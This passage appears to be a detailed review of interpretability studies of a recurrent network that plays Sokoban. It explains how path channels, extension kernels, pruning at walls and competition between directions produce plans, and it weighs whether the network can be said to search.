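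Success rates for the agent's own path were above 90 percent in Bush and colleagues' study but at most 20.7 percent in Taufeeque and colleagues'. Differences between the tests may explain the gap. Bush and colleagues edited the whole of the short route at every step. In their Agent-Shortcut levels, the edited stretch contained no boxes, so the agent could also choose its path freely. On standard levels, many moves are pushes, and the box's route then determines where the agent must go. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later concluded that the agent-movement information in their network affects behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box. Their tests included pushes, which would lower the score.

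### Path channels

Instead of training probes, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked at the hidden-state channels one by one. In many of them, the active squares traced a path that the agent or a box would later take. The researchers sorted all 96 channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What the activations represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
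| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

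The first three groups contain 59 channels in total, called path channels. A path channel for "box right" is active at each square from which a box will move right. Some channels signal this with large negative values instead of positive ones, but they work the same way. The network has several channels for each direction. One advantage is speed, since a path can grow by about one square per layer when every layer has its own channel for that direction.

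Researchers who sort channels by eye may see the patterns they hope to find, so the researchers checked their labels with a linear regression. They predicted each channel's activations from the current board alone, then from the board and the agent's future moves. Including future moves raised the average correlation from 21 to 66 percent for box-movement channels and from 13 to 51 percent for agent-movement channels. For entity channels, it rose only from 71 to 77 percent, as expected of channels that mark objects. For unlabelled channels, it rose from 16 to 40 percent, which suggests that some of them also carry information about future moves.

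#### Two pushes from one square

The labels in the probe studies record only the next push from each square, so the probes cannot show a later push from the same square in another direction. For example, the agent may be going to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The probes could show only the first push, but the network has to keep track of both.

The hidden state represents future moves in separate channels for different time ranges. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel predicts moves at different distances into the future, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a channel is more active in a randomly chosen case where the move will happen than in one where it will not, so 50 percent is chance. Short-term channels predicted moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels predicted best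 from about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

In the example, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at the square before the first push. The long-term "down" channel feeds into the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel blocks this input by sending a strong negative signal to the short-term "down" channel's $j$ gate.

After the first push, the next observation shows the box and the agent in new positions. The encoder responds with a signal opposite in sign to the plan, which erases the completed move from the plan. The "right" channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the "down" move passes into the short-term channel. The long-term activation then fades for every direction except up.

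#### Wiping and editing the channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should depend on their memory more than on the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium levels. At each step, they set the previous values of the chosen channels to zero, which erased whatever those channels had carried over from earlier steps. The network could still recompute the channels from the observation and the remaining channels.

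Wiping all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The memory that matters for solving these levels is therefore mainly in the path channels. The network still solved some levels with all the path channels wiped, so on those levels it must either rebuild enough of its plan at every move or act without one.

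The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and tested this on 10,000 moves. As in the best-case test from 2024, they counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative actions worked.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
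| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are the least surprising, because those channels come immediately before the output. The score for box-movement channels is more informative, since an edit there must pass through several more stages before it affects the action. The channels beat the probe by more than 30 points for the agent's path but by less than four points for boxes, a difference within the margin of error. The size of these differences is uncertain because the probe scores come from hard levels, and the channel tests may have used easier ones.

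Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to how probes learn. A probe learns to use any activation that helps it predict, whether or not the network uses that activation to choose a move. Their probes gave weight to both the path channels and channels that only correlated with the agent's future moves. An edit along a probe's weight vector therefore changes both kinds of channel, so part of the edit has no effect and part may disturb unrelated computations. An edit to a path channel changes only the activation that the network uses to choose moves.

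Reading channels directly also makes the network's weights easier to interpret. If one channel represents "box down" and another represents "box right", the kernel connecting them describes how one planned move influences the other. The researchers later used these kernels to study how the network constructs plans.

The researchers labeled the channels of a single network by hand, which took a great deal of work. To check whether the result was more general, they wrote a program that labels a channel if its AUC for some kind of future move is above 95 percent. They ran it on this network and on four others that they had trained from different random starting points. It found between 28 and 38 planning channels in each network, including both short-term and long-term ones. On the original network, the program's box and agent labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 score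 of 73.7 percent. The evidence that path channels exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact number in each group.

### From the plan to the next move

The network has to plan the agent's path as well as the boxes' routes. To push a box down, for example, the agent has to stand on the square above it. One kernel that Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined copies the path in a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, one square higher. The agent-movement channels also build paths from the agent to the boxes, which the agent follows between pushes. Planning the box routes first fits what Bush and colleagues noticed in the other network, where the decoded box routes contained fewer mistakes than the agent's path and most of the agent's mistakes occurred between pushes.

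The agent-movement channels now contain a whole path, from which the network must extract a single move. It does this with four grid-next-action channels, one for each direction. These copy the agent-movement channels, and some of their gates subtract the box paths from the agent paths. In one example, this leaves activation only at the agent's square. A channel that marks the agent's position during the first tick strengthens the activation there. The agent-movement channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three directions. By the second tick, the next-action channel for the coming move is strongly active at the agent's square.

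The network then takes the maximum of that channel over the whole board and copies it to every square of the matching pooled-next-action channel. After the third tick, the output head reads these channels and selects the move. The copying probably makes the output head's task easier, because the head has separate weights for every square and would otherwise have to learn to recognise the same move at each position the agent could occupy.

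Some channels represent different things at different ticks. For example, the channel that marks the agent's position in the first tick is also the pooled-next-action channel for "left" in the third. A channel's label can therefore be accurate for only some ticks.

This account explains how the network chooses its next move from a map of future moves, but not how it orders moves of different boxes. For a single box, the path gives the order, because each push leaves the box on the next marked square. With several boxes, the path channels show where each will go and roughly how soon, but not which one the agent should move first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not yet know how or when the network switches between boxes.

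## How the network works out where a push leads

The network fills its path channels with its convolution kernels, so a long route has to grow over several layers and ticks. Bush and colleagues used probes to observe this growth. In some examples the decoded route grew forward from a box, in others it grew backward from a target, and on some boards several routes grew at the same time. These examples led them to compare the network's method to a search from both ends, but the decoded plans don't show what makes the routes grow.

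In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the network's weights. The paper is an earlier version of the one on path channels and examines the same network. Weights have an advantage over activations as evidence because they stay the same on every board, so a kernel that lengthens paths should also do so on levels nobody has looked at yet. To find which kernels mattered for a channel, the researchers ranked its inputs by the most activation each one added to any square.

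### Marking the ends of a route

The first marks in the path channels come from the encoder, whose 32 numbers per square are hard to interpret by themselves. The network could mix them in almost any way and undo the mixing in the next layer, so a single encoder weight has no fixed meaning. However, the encoder is linear, and so is the convolution that carries its output to each gate. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore merge all three convolutions into one:

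$$W_{\text{combined}} = W_{\text{gate}} * W_2 * W_1$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder's two layers, and $W_{\text{gate}}$ is the kernel that one gate applies to the encoder's output. Applying $W_{\text{combined}}$ to the image gives exactly what the encoder adds to that gate, apart from a constant and small errors at the edge of the board. Each encoder layer has a 4×4 kernel and the gate has a 3×3 kernel, so the combined kernel covers 9×9 squares and reaches four squares in every direction. It acts directly on the colours of the image, where the agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red, so the colours in the kernel show which objects it responds to.

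In the first layer, the combined kernels for the box-movement channels respond to objects a few squares away. For the "box right" direction, a box or the agent activates squares to its right, where a route to the right would begin, and a target activates squares to its left, where such a route would end. One of the "box right" channels starts routes only from the squares of the box and the agent.

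These first marks are guesses, because the combined kernel adds up contributions from separate squares without checking whether a route is open. On a board where a box can reach its target by going either down then right or right then down, parts of both routes are visible by the second tick.

The network seems able to start a plan from the boxes and targets alone. Bush and colleagues found that it still formed plans when they removed the agent from the board, although it had never been trained on such boards. A procedure that worked outwards from the agent's position would have had no starting point.

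### Lengthening a path by one square

Once a path has begun, plan-extension kernels lengthen it. To see how they work, let $p_a(s)$ be the activation at square $s$ of a channel for pushes in direction $a$, and let $\Delta_a$ be a step of one square in that direction. If the agent pushes a box off square $s$ in direction $a$, the box lands on $s + \Delta_a$. If the box is to continue in the same direction, its next push must start from there. In simplified form, the forward kernel adds activation to that next square:

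$$p_a(s+\Delta_a) \mathrel{+}= w\,p_a(s)$$

The backward kernel applies the same fact in reverse. If the plan needs a box to leave square $s$ in direction $a$, the box must first get to $s$, and a push from the square before it would achieve this:

$$p_a(s-\Delta_a) \mathrel{+}= w'\,p_a(s)$$

Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan-extension kernels. Turn plan-extension kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction $b$. After a push in direction $a$, the box is on $s + \Delta_a$, and the agent could push it in direction $b$ from that square:

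$$p_b(s+\Delta_a) \mathrel{+}= v\,p_a(s)$$

The network also uses the same turn kernel for backward paths, where the kernel marks a push from another direction that could have brought the box to the current square.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path tends to go straight for as long as it can. According to the conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the network first extends a path along its own direction, then adds turns near walls or next to squares where a path in a perpendicular direction is active. The agent-movement channels have their own forward and backward extension kernels, which lengthen the agent's route in the same way.

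The linear kernels for "box right" extend a path one square to the right and left, and those for "box down" extend it one square down and up. The shift matches the change in position that the channel's own push would cause. A kernel that merely blurred an image would also spread activation to neighbouring squares, but equally in all directions. If pushing a box to the right moved it diagonally, the same kernels would produce routes that no box could follow. The kernels therefore contain a fact about the environment, which the network learned without having to predict a board.

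### Where a path stops

On its own, the forward kernel's shift would extend a path past the target and through the next wall. The network prevents this by adding negative contributions to the path channels at walls, targets and squares next to boxes. Some of these contributions come directly from the encoder, and others come from the entity channels, which mark features of the board such as the targets.

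Taufeeque and colleagues show how this works in a "box right" channel whose path is already complete. The extension kernels keep adding activation past the ends of the path, while the encoder and the target channels subtract it. The two effects cancel, so the path stays the same length, but this cancellation has to happen at every tick.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Take a row of seven squares with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 6. The agent must push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The following weights are invented, and only the "box right" direction is included:

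- The encoder adds 1 at square 2, where the forward path begins, and at square 5, where the backward path begins.
- Each extension kernel passes on 0.8 of a square's activation, one to the right and the other to the left.
- Stopping signals subtract 2 at square 1, behind the box, and at square 6, the target.
- The result is cut off below 0 and above 1, in place of the network's smoother squashing functions.

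| | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first pass, square 3 receives 0.8 from square 2 and square 4 receives 0.8 from square 5, which closes the gap. On the second pass, both squares receive activation from both sides and reach the maximum. The path also spreads towards squares 1 and 6 on each pass, but the stopping signals cancel this.

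A forward path alone would have needed three passes to get from square 2 to square 5. Searching from both ends saves more passes over longer distances. For a straight route of twelve pushes, a forward path needs eleven passes, while paths from both ends meet after five. Bush and colleagues suggest that searching from both ends may explain why this type of network rivals architectures designed to search forward. A classical search program benefits mainly by examining fewer positions, because their number grows steeply with depth. The DRC updates every square on every pass anyway, so it benefits mainly by finishing sooner.

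Now put a wall on square 4, with a stopping signal of the same strength.

| | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 (wall) | 5 | 6 (target) | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two halves never meet, no matter how many passes follow. The mark on square 3 is wrong because a push to the right from there would hit the wall. The example cannot correct it because it cuts activations off at zero. In the real network, activations at a wall can become negative, and the extension kernels then carry the negative values back along the path. This backtracking removes marks that lead nowhere.

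If the squares above and below the row are open floor, a turn kernel can also start a detour. With an invented turn weight of 0.3, the mark on square 2 in the "box right" channel adds 0.3 to square 3 in the "box up" and "box down" channels. These marks start weaker than those on the straight path, but linear kernels for the new directions can extend them around the wall.

### Several channels for each direction

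Having several channels for one direction speeds up planning if they are in different layers. Within a tick, each layer passes its output to the next, so the second layer can extend a path from the first by one square, and the third can extend it by another. A network with path channels in only one layer could extend its paths only once per tick.

The channels are spread unevenly. Taufeeque and colleagues label two channels for "box right" in each of the three layers, but none specifically for "box down" in the third layer. In that layer, a path of downward pushes would have to continue in one of the channels that combine several directions.

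With a suitable channel in every layer, a path could grow by up to nine squares in the nine layers that the network runs before each move. This is enough to cross the 8×8 playing area in a straight line. On a larger 20×20 board, the researchers found paths that already extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target. They write that this took four steps, but they probably meant four ticks, because the image they refer to shows the first tick of the second move, which is the fourth tick overall. In that case the paths grew at close to the maximum rate, since four ticks contain twelve layers and the encoder adds a head start of a few squares. If they meant four moves, the paths grew much more slowly than the architecture allows.

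### Erasing a move after making it

The combined kernels produce the encoder's signal that erases a completed move. For many path channels, these kernels include filters that respond to the agent, a box or a target, often with the opposite sign to the plan. On the first tick after a move, the filter for the agent subtracts the plan's activation at the agent's new square.

In the example without a wall, the first push puts the box on square 3 and the agent on square 2. The agent's filter clears square 2 by subtraction. The subtraction has to continue while the agent stands there, because square 3 is still active and the backward kernel would otherwise mark square 2 again. The path keeps shrinking behind the box this way until the box reaches the target.

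The same mechanism explains why the network keeps its plan during thinking steps. The agent stays on the same square, so no filter removes a step from the plan, and the extension kernels keep extending it.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider the update further evidence that the network has an internal transition model. It is weaker evidence than the extension kernels, because the network erases a step after the result appears in its observation. It can do this by recognising where the agent and boxes are now, without predicting where they will be.

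### How regular the kernels are

The extension kernels look messier in the weights than in the equations. Because of the channels' offsets, a kernel that seems to shift activation by two squares may shift it by only one. Some channels mark a path with negative values, which reverses the signs of the weights. Each kernel also acts on the path through gates, mainly $i$ and $o$, whose outputs the network then multiplies.

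More seriously, the clearest pictures of the kernels are averages over many channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted every kernel that connects one "box down" channel to another, many had the expected shape, but most did not. Their account can still hold, because a gate receives the sum of all its inputs, so several irregular kernels can together lengthen a path even if none of them would do so cleanly alone. But the average gives every kernel equal weight, whereas the gate receives more from channels that are more active. The averaged picture is therefore a simplified description of what the weights do together.

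On boards much larger than those in training, a path's activation fades as the path gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, paths reached further and the network solved some levels it had failed before. This is some causal evidence that those kernels extend the plan, although the change also strengthened many kernels with other functions.

These findings all come from one trained network. In the earlier version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues said they were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks would learn the same algorithm, but could not prove it. They noted that several groups had independently trained such networks and found similar performance and gains from thinking time. That argument is fairly weak, since networks with different mechanisms can reach similar scores.

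Evidence from inside other networks is more useful. The four networks that the researchers trained from other random seeds also have path channels. They probably have similar extension kernels too, since something has to fill those channels square by square. However, the number of channels does not show what shape the kernels have, or whether most of them are as irregular as in the first network. The plans decoded from Bush and colleagues' network also grew from both ends. But all of these are DRC(3,3) networks playing Sokoban, and their convolutions make local rules easy to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a transformer or a convolutional ResNet may learn a different algorithm.

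### How much of a transition model this is

A complete transition model for Sokoban would return the whole next board. The extension kernels contain one part of this, the square where a pushed box lands. The stopping signals add the constraint that paths can't run through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues have described the result in stronger and weaker terms. The title of their earlier paper refers to a transition model, and their slides label the kernels "Transition (world) model". In the abstract of the final version, they call the kernels "part of a learned transition model", which fits the evidence best.

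The largest piece missing from the Sokoban network is a representation of the whole board after a move. An ordinary search program computes that board for each move and can then check anything about it, such as whether another box is now stuck. Researchers have not found any place where the network stores the board as it will look three pushes later. The path channels imply where each box will be, but the network handles the boxes separately and does not combine their future positions into one state.

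A push also requires the agent to get behind the box, and walls or other boxes may make that impossible. A kernel that shifts a box's path by one square does not account for this. The network derives the agent's route from the boxes' routes, but an extension kernel can mark a push before the network has found a route to get the agent into position.

The researchers can only partly explain how the network handles interactions between boxes. Long-term channels let two boxes use the same square at different times. But suppose one box blocks a corridor that another will need, and the plan moves the first box away. The second box's route is possible only after that move. A stopping signal based on the current image would block that route, so the network needs some way to allow for the change. The researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, so they cannot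 yet explain how it coordinates such plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed that paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets, provided these are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels alone do not explain this, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and so should lengthen a path in the same way wherever the floor is open. The researchers suspect that some of the channels they could not label act as heuristics on difficult levels. If those channels also influence the direction in which paths grow, the network's information about where a push leads and its preference for certain pushes affect the same activations from the first few ticks.

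## How the network drops bad plans and chooses between good ones

The extension kernels lengthen a path whether or not it leads anywhere, so they often build dead ends. On an open board, they may also build several working routes. Before the agent can act, the network must remove the dead ends and choose one route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that both happen in the path channels, largely through the same kernels that build the routes.

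### Backing out of a dead end

Their main example is a 20×20 level. The network's output head only fits 10×10 boards, so on larger ones the researchers keep the recurrent core unchanged and replace the head with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. On ordinary medium levels, this probe picks the same move as the head about 78 percent of the time.

One path grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target. The backward path grows in the opposite direction to its pushes, so a chain of downward pushes grows upwards. At a junction, this path can continue upwards with "box down" pushes or turn left with "box right" pushes. Because the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, "box down" gets far more activation and the path continues upwards. When it reaches a wall, it turns left with "box right" pushes and runs into a second wall.

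The output gate $o$ is strongly negative on wall squares, which makes the path channel negative there too. The extension kernels act on negative values just as they do on positive ones. With a forward weight of 0.8, for example, an activation of −1 at the wall subtracts 0.8 from the next square in the direction of the push. Because the path grew backward to the wall, the forward kernel carries the negative values back along it. When their effect reaches the junction, "box down" weakens there and "box right" can take its place. A new path then grows to the left and joins the one from the box. The negative values at the wall are visible at step 5 of the episode, and the correct route is complete by step 28.

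To test whether the negative values caused the retreat, the researchers replaced the activations near the second wall with their absolute values. The path no longer retreated, and the network tried to join the two ends straight through the wall.

A textbook backtracking program keeps a list of branches it has not tried and returns to the most recent one. The DRC does not seem to need such a list. The left branch gets some activation when the path first reaches the junction, and it becomes the stronger one once the upward branch's activation fades.

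Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the intervention on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half of its activation in a single step, just after a neighbouring square in the same channel had been negative. When they made the neighbour positive, the planned square kept its activation in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other causes of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and rules of thumb that prevent deadlocks. They expect the figure would be higher without such cases, but did not test this.

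These results support the mechanism but may overstate its strength. Changing an activation from −0.8 to +0.8 removes inhibition but also adds support, because the extension kernels pass positive activation to the next square. Setting the neighbour's activation to zero would have separated the two effects. The test measures whether a square stays active, but not how often a better route grows after the network prunes a bad one.

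Backtracking also depends on the balance of the weights. Multiplying the hidden-state kernels by 1.2, the change that helped the network on large boards, also lets it solve a 40×40 version of this level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan gets stuck in a loop and the network cannot back out of it, while activations elsewhere change chaotically from step to step. Stronger kernels may allow a wrong path to sustain itself against the negative values from the wall. (The paper's main text says that a factor of 1.4 solves a 40×40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.)

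### Competition between directions

Backtracking does not help the network choose when every route works. On the board where the box can start by going down then right or right then down, the "box down" and "box right" channels begin with similar activations on the box's square, but one dominates by the sixth tick.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to a winner-takes-all mechanism. On average, the kernels that connect short-term path channels for different directions have negative weights, so the channels inhibit each other on the same square. Each direction also strengthens itself, which makes a small lead grow. Suppose that on every pass, each channel doubles its own activation and subtracts its rival's, with the results cut off below 0 and above 1. These weights are invented, but they show the effect:

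| | "Box down" | "Box right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After one pass | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After two passes | 1 | 0.1 |
| After three passes | 1 | 0 |

In this example, an exact tie would never resolve. In the trained network, "box down" strengthens itself more than "box right" does, which breaks ties. The extension kernels then spread the result along the route. Long-term channels don't compete, so they can keep a later push from the same square.

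The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the slightly stronger route takes over during steps 1 and 2. When they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct causal evidence, but it comes from a single level they built for the test. Finding out how much the agent's play depends on the mechanism would require zeroing the same kernels and measuring the solve rate on ordinary levels.

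The agent sometimes starts moving before it has committed to one path. In one level from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper, the agent can reach a box by two equally good paths. It takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and goes left. When the researchers used a probe to write one of the paths into the activations, the agent followed that path all the way. The 2025 paper reports that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the agent chooses, even when the switch makes no sense for solving the level. A mechanism that amplifies small differences could cause this, but the researchers cannot yet explain these cases.

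#### When the competition appears in training

To find out when the mechanism develops, Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies of the network that they had saved during training. For each copy, they averaged the weights that connect a direction's short-term box channels to themselves (self) and to the channels for other directions (cross). They combined the two averages into one measure:

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

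This measure equals +1 when directions strengthen themselves and inhibit each other, and −1 when they do the reverse. For the first 10 million training steps, it was about −1 and the weights were close to zero. It reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through the 2 billion-step training run. This fits the behavioural results, since most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps.

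However, the measure reaches +1 as soon as the two averages have the right signs, no matter how small they are. Averages of 0.005 and −0.002 give the same score as the final averages of about 0.5 and −0.2. The pattern was therefore present at 19 million steps, but the weights kept growing long afterwards. The kernels that connect a direction to itself also include the linear extension kernels, so part of the change may reflect the network learning to lengthen paths. According to the paper, extension kernels and competition emerge in distinct phases, but this measure cannot separate them.

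According to the main text, the mechanism also exists in all four networks trained from other random seeds. The appendix reports the pattern only in "most networks" and includes cases where the connections between directions are weaker instead of negative. This evidence comes from average weights and is weaker than the ablation on the original network.

### What the activations measure

When two directions compete, the network chooses the one with the higher activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare path activations to a Q function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. On this view, the activation of the "box right" channel at a square is a score for pushing a box right from there.

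In a deterministic game, the Q function for the best possible play satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value of an action therefore depends on the value of the best action after it. The backward extension kernel does something similar when it passes activation from a later push to the one before it. Targets are a source of positive activation and walls are a source of negative activation, and both can affect pushes many squares away. The winner-takes-all mechanism plays roughly the role of the maximum.

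Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge two differences between the path activations and a Q function. First, a Q function would give longer routes lower values, because each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and later rewards count for less. The path activations do not seem to reflect either effect. Second, a Q function would not favour "box down" over "box right" when both are equally good.

The forward kernel also makes the path channels' activations differ from values. The value of a push should depend only on what can follow it, but the forward kernel adds activation to a square because the box can reach it. A path channel therefore combines information about whether a box can reach a square and whether a push from there leads to a target. Its activations are more like evidence that a push belongs to a connected route than estimates of how much reward the push will bring.

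#### The search for a value for each plan

The network also has a value head, required for training, that explicitly estimates the return. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the value head's output from the recurrent layers, hoping to find a value for each plan. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variance, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0 to 79.2 percent. The researchers checked whether the single-square probes' outputs matched the values of different plans, but found no such pattern.

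The whole-board probes kept almost all of their accuracy when the researchers gave them only each channel's average over the board. The researchers therefore suspect that these probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, since this number almost fully determines the value. In the later paper, they suggest that the value head itself probably counts active squares in the path channels. If so, the network uses the length of its plan to predict its return, although it does not seem to use this length to choose between routes.

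The researchers did not find a value for each plan, but this is weak evidence that no such values exist. They trained the probes on one number per board, the value of the agent's position given how it will play. They had no labels for the values of plans the network considered and rejected. A score used only to choose between directions on a square need not resemble the value head's output, so these probes could easily miss it.

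### A longer route that beat a shorter one

The strongest evidence that path activations do not depend on path length comes from a level with two paths from a box to a target, a 13-step path on the left and a 7-step path on the right. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote both paths into the network's starting hidden state, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both paths then reached the target, but the longer one had the higher activation when it got there, and the network kept it and pruned the shorter one.

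This is a poor choice by the standard of the training reward. If the box is the only one in the level and every move is a push, the 7-step route gives a discounted return of about 8.5 and the 13-step route about 6.5. When the researchers instead left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter path.

They conclude that the network favours the valid plan that is closest to completion. This is normally also the shorter plan, because the network starts all its paths at about the same time and they grow at a limited speed. If a path grows by one square per pass from each end, a straight route of 7 pushes is complete after three passes and one of 13 pushes after six, so the shorter route has three passes in which to suppress the longer one. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all positions at one distance before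 moving on to the next, finds short routes for a similar reason, without calculating and comparing the lengths of complete routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network picks the path that connects to the target first. This explanation is plausible and fits the result with three and two squares left, but it does not explain why the longer path won when both had two squares left. In that case, the strength of the activation decided which path won, and the researchers attribute the difference in strength to the linear extension kernels. They do not report testing a mirrored version of the level, so a bias towards certain directions could also have contributed. The experiment covers one level, with a hidden state that the network might never produce by itself. It shows that the network can prefer a much longer route, but not how often this happens in normal play.

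If the speed and strength of a plan's growth determine whether the network chooses it, the network might also choose a straighter route over a slightly shorter winding one, because the turn kernels are weaker than the linear ones. This could be tested without editing the hidden state.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path activations as a learned value function that differs from the training reward "in benign ways". A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective, so the argument that this network is one depends partly on whether the value function counts as the network's own objective.

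### Whether the network searches

The three papers differ on whether the network searches, although Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three. All four people who wrote the 2025 paper also worked on the 2024 one.

Bush and colleagues argue that their agent applies a learned search algorithm to an implicit model of its environment. Their evidence includes levels in which the decoded plan changes after what looks like an evaluation. In one level, the plan first sends a box down a corridor by a short route. The box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of these boxes cannot reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the plan redirects the other box.

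Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new plan that avoided the wall. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not others. They suggest that the network may represent some routes as complete and stop looking for alternatives.

The mechanisms in the other group's network could explain some of these observations. A new wall would produce negative activation and prune the route that crosses it. A completed route could suppress a new shortcut before it grows, which would explain why removing a wall sometimes has no effect. But neither pruning at walls nor competition between directions explains how the network detects that a box would cut the agent off, or that a box has only one possible target. The examples are stronger evidence that plans change than they are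 for any explanation of the changes, because Bush and colleagues chose them by hand and describe them as suggestive.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also saw plans change. In one level, their probe first decoded a route down and right for a box, then a different route. But they found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once or compares their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly, both because of this and because thinking steps correlated only weakly with the work done by A*, though they noted that the rest of their evidence was compatible with search.

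Their main probe was poorly suited to finding competing plans because it gives one answer per square. If "box down" and "box right" are both active where a box stands, the probe outputs only the direction with the higher score. A year later, the team looked at individual channels and found both directions active at the same time.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 paper says the network implements bidirectional search, although its abstract uses the more cautious phrase "planning-like algorithm". Its findings can be compared with the team's 2024 definition, which requires the network to evaluate several plans and select the one with the highest value.

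The network generates several plans, at least for a single box, and evaluates them in a limited way. If later pushes on a route would move the box into a wall, the activation for an earlier push on that route weakens, so the evaluation depends on a predicted consequence. However, the activations do not account for the length of the route, and the known mechanisms do not check how a plan would affect the other boxes.

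Whether the network selects the plan with the highest value depends on what counts as a value. If any number that settles a choice counts, the network qualifies, but so does an image classifier that picks the label with the highest score. If the value has to estimate the return, the longer-path experiment is strong evidence against calling this search. The 2024 definition falls between these two, since it allows search to use heuristics and partial models. It seems reasonable to require that the score depend on where each plan leads, and path activations meet that standard. In this sense the network searches, although it chooses between directions one square at a time instead of giving each complete plan a single score.

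Bush and colleagues' definition of planning is easier to satisfy because it only requires the network to evaluate its plans and act on them, without making them compete. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied meets this definition. It abandons a route because the route leads into a wall, which counts as evaluation, and the earlier edits to the path channels showed that its plans influence its actions. For Bush and colleagues' own network, the evidence of evaluation is weaker. They give examples of the network changing plans but did not causally test why it changed them.

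At each tick, the network spreads activation over the board, and this continues until the activation settles. This can still be a form of search, because an algorithm can search without keeping a list of candidates and examining them one by one. The activation spreads according to how boxes move, and some of it represents routes that the agent never takes.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, especially "value" and "evaluate". The later paper answers the factual question of whether several plans exist at once, but only for routes of a single box. It is still unclear whether the network compares solutions to the whole level, including which box goes to which target and in what order. These decisions cause much of the difficulty in Sokoban. If the network makes them with learned heuristics and compares only the routes of individual boxes, its search covers the easier part of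 the game.

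## Evidence from other networks and tasks

The detailed evidence about learned planning comes from DRC(3,3) networks that play Sokoban. This combination favours planning because the hidden state has the shape of the board, the network runs nine layers of computation before each move, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Networks and tasks that lack one or more of these features give some idea of which features matter, although researchers have studied most of these other cases much less closely.

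### Other networks that play Sokoban

Bush and colleagues and, in their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on other networks. Some of the main findings carried over:

| Network | Can probes decode future moves? | Does the decoded plan improve with computation? | Do edits change the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in the later layers | Yes | Yes, with stronger edits |
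| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mostly moves in the near future | Yes | Not reported |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Yes | Yes, from layer to layer | Yes, with stronger edits |
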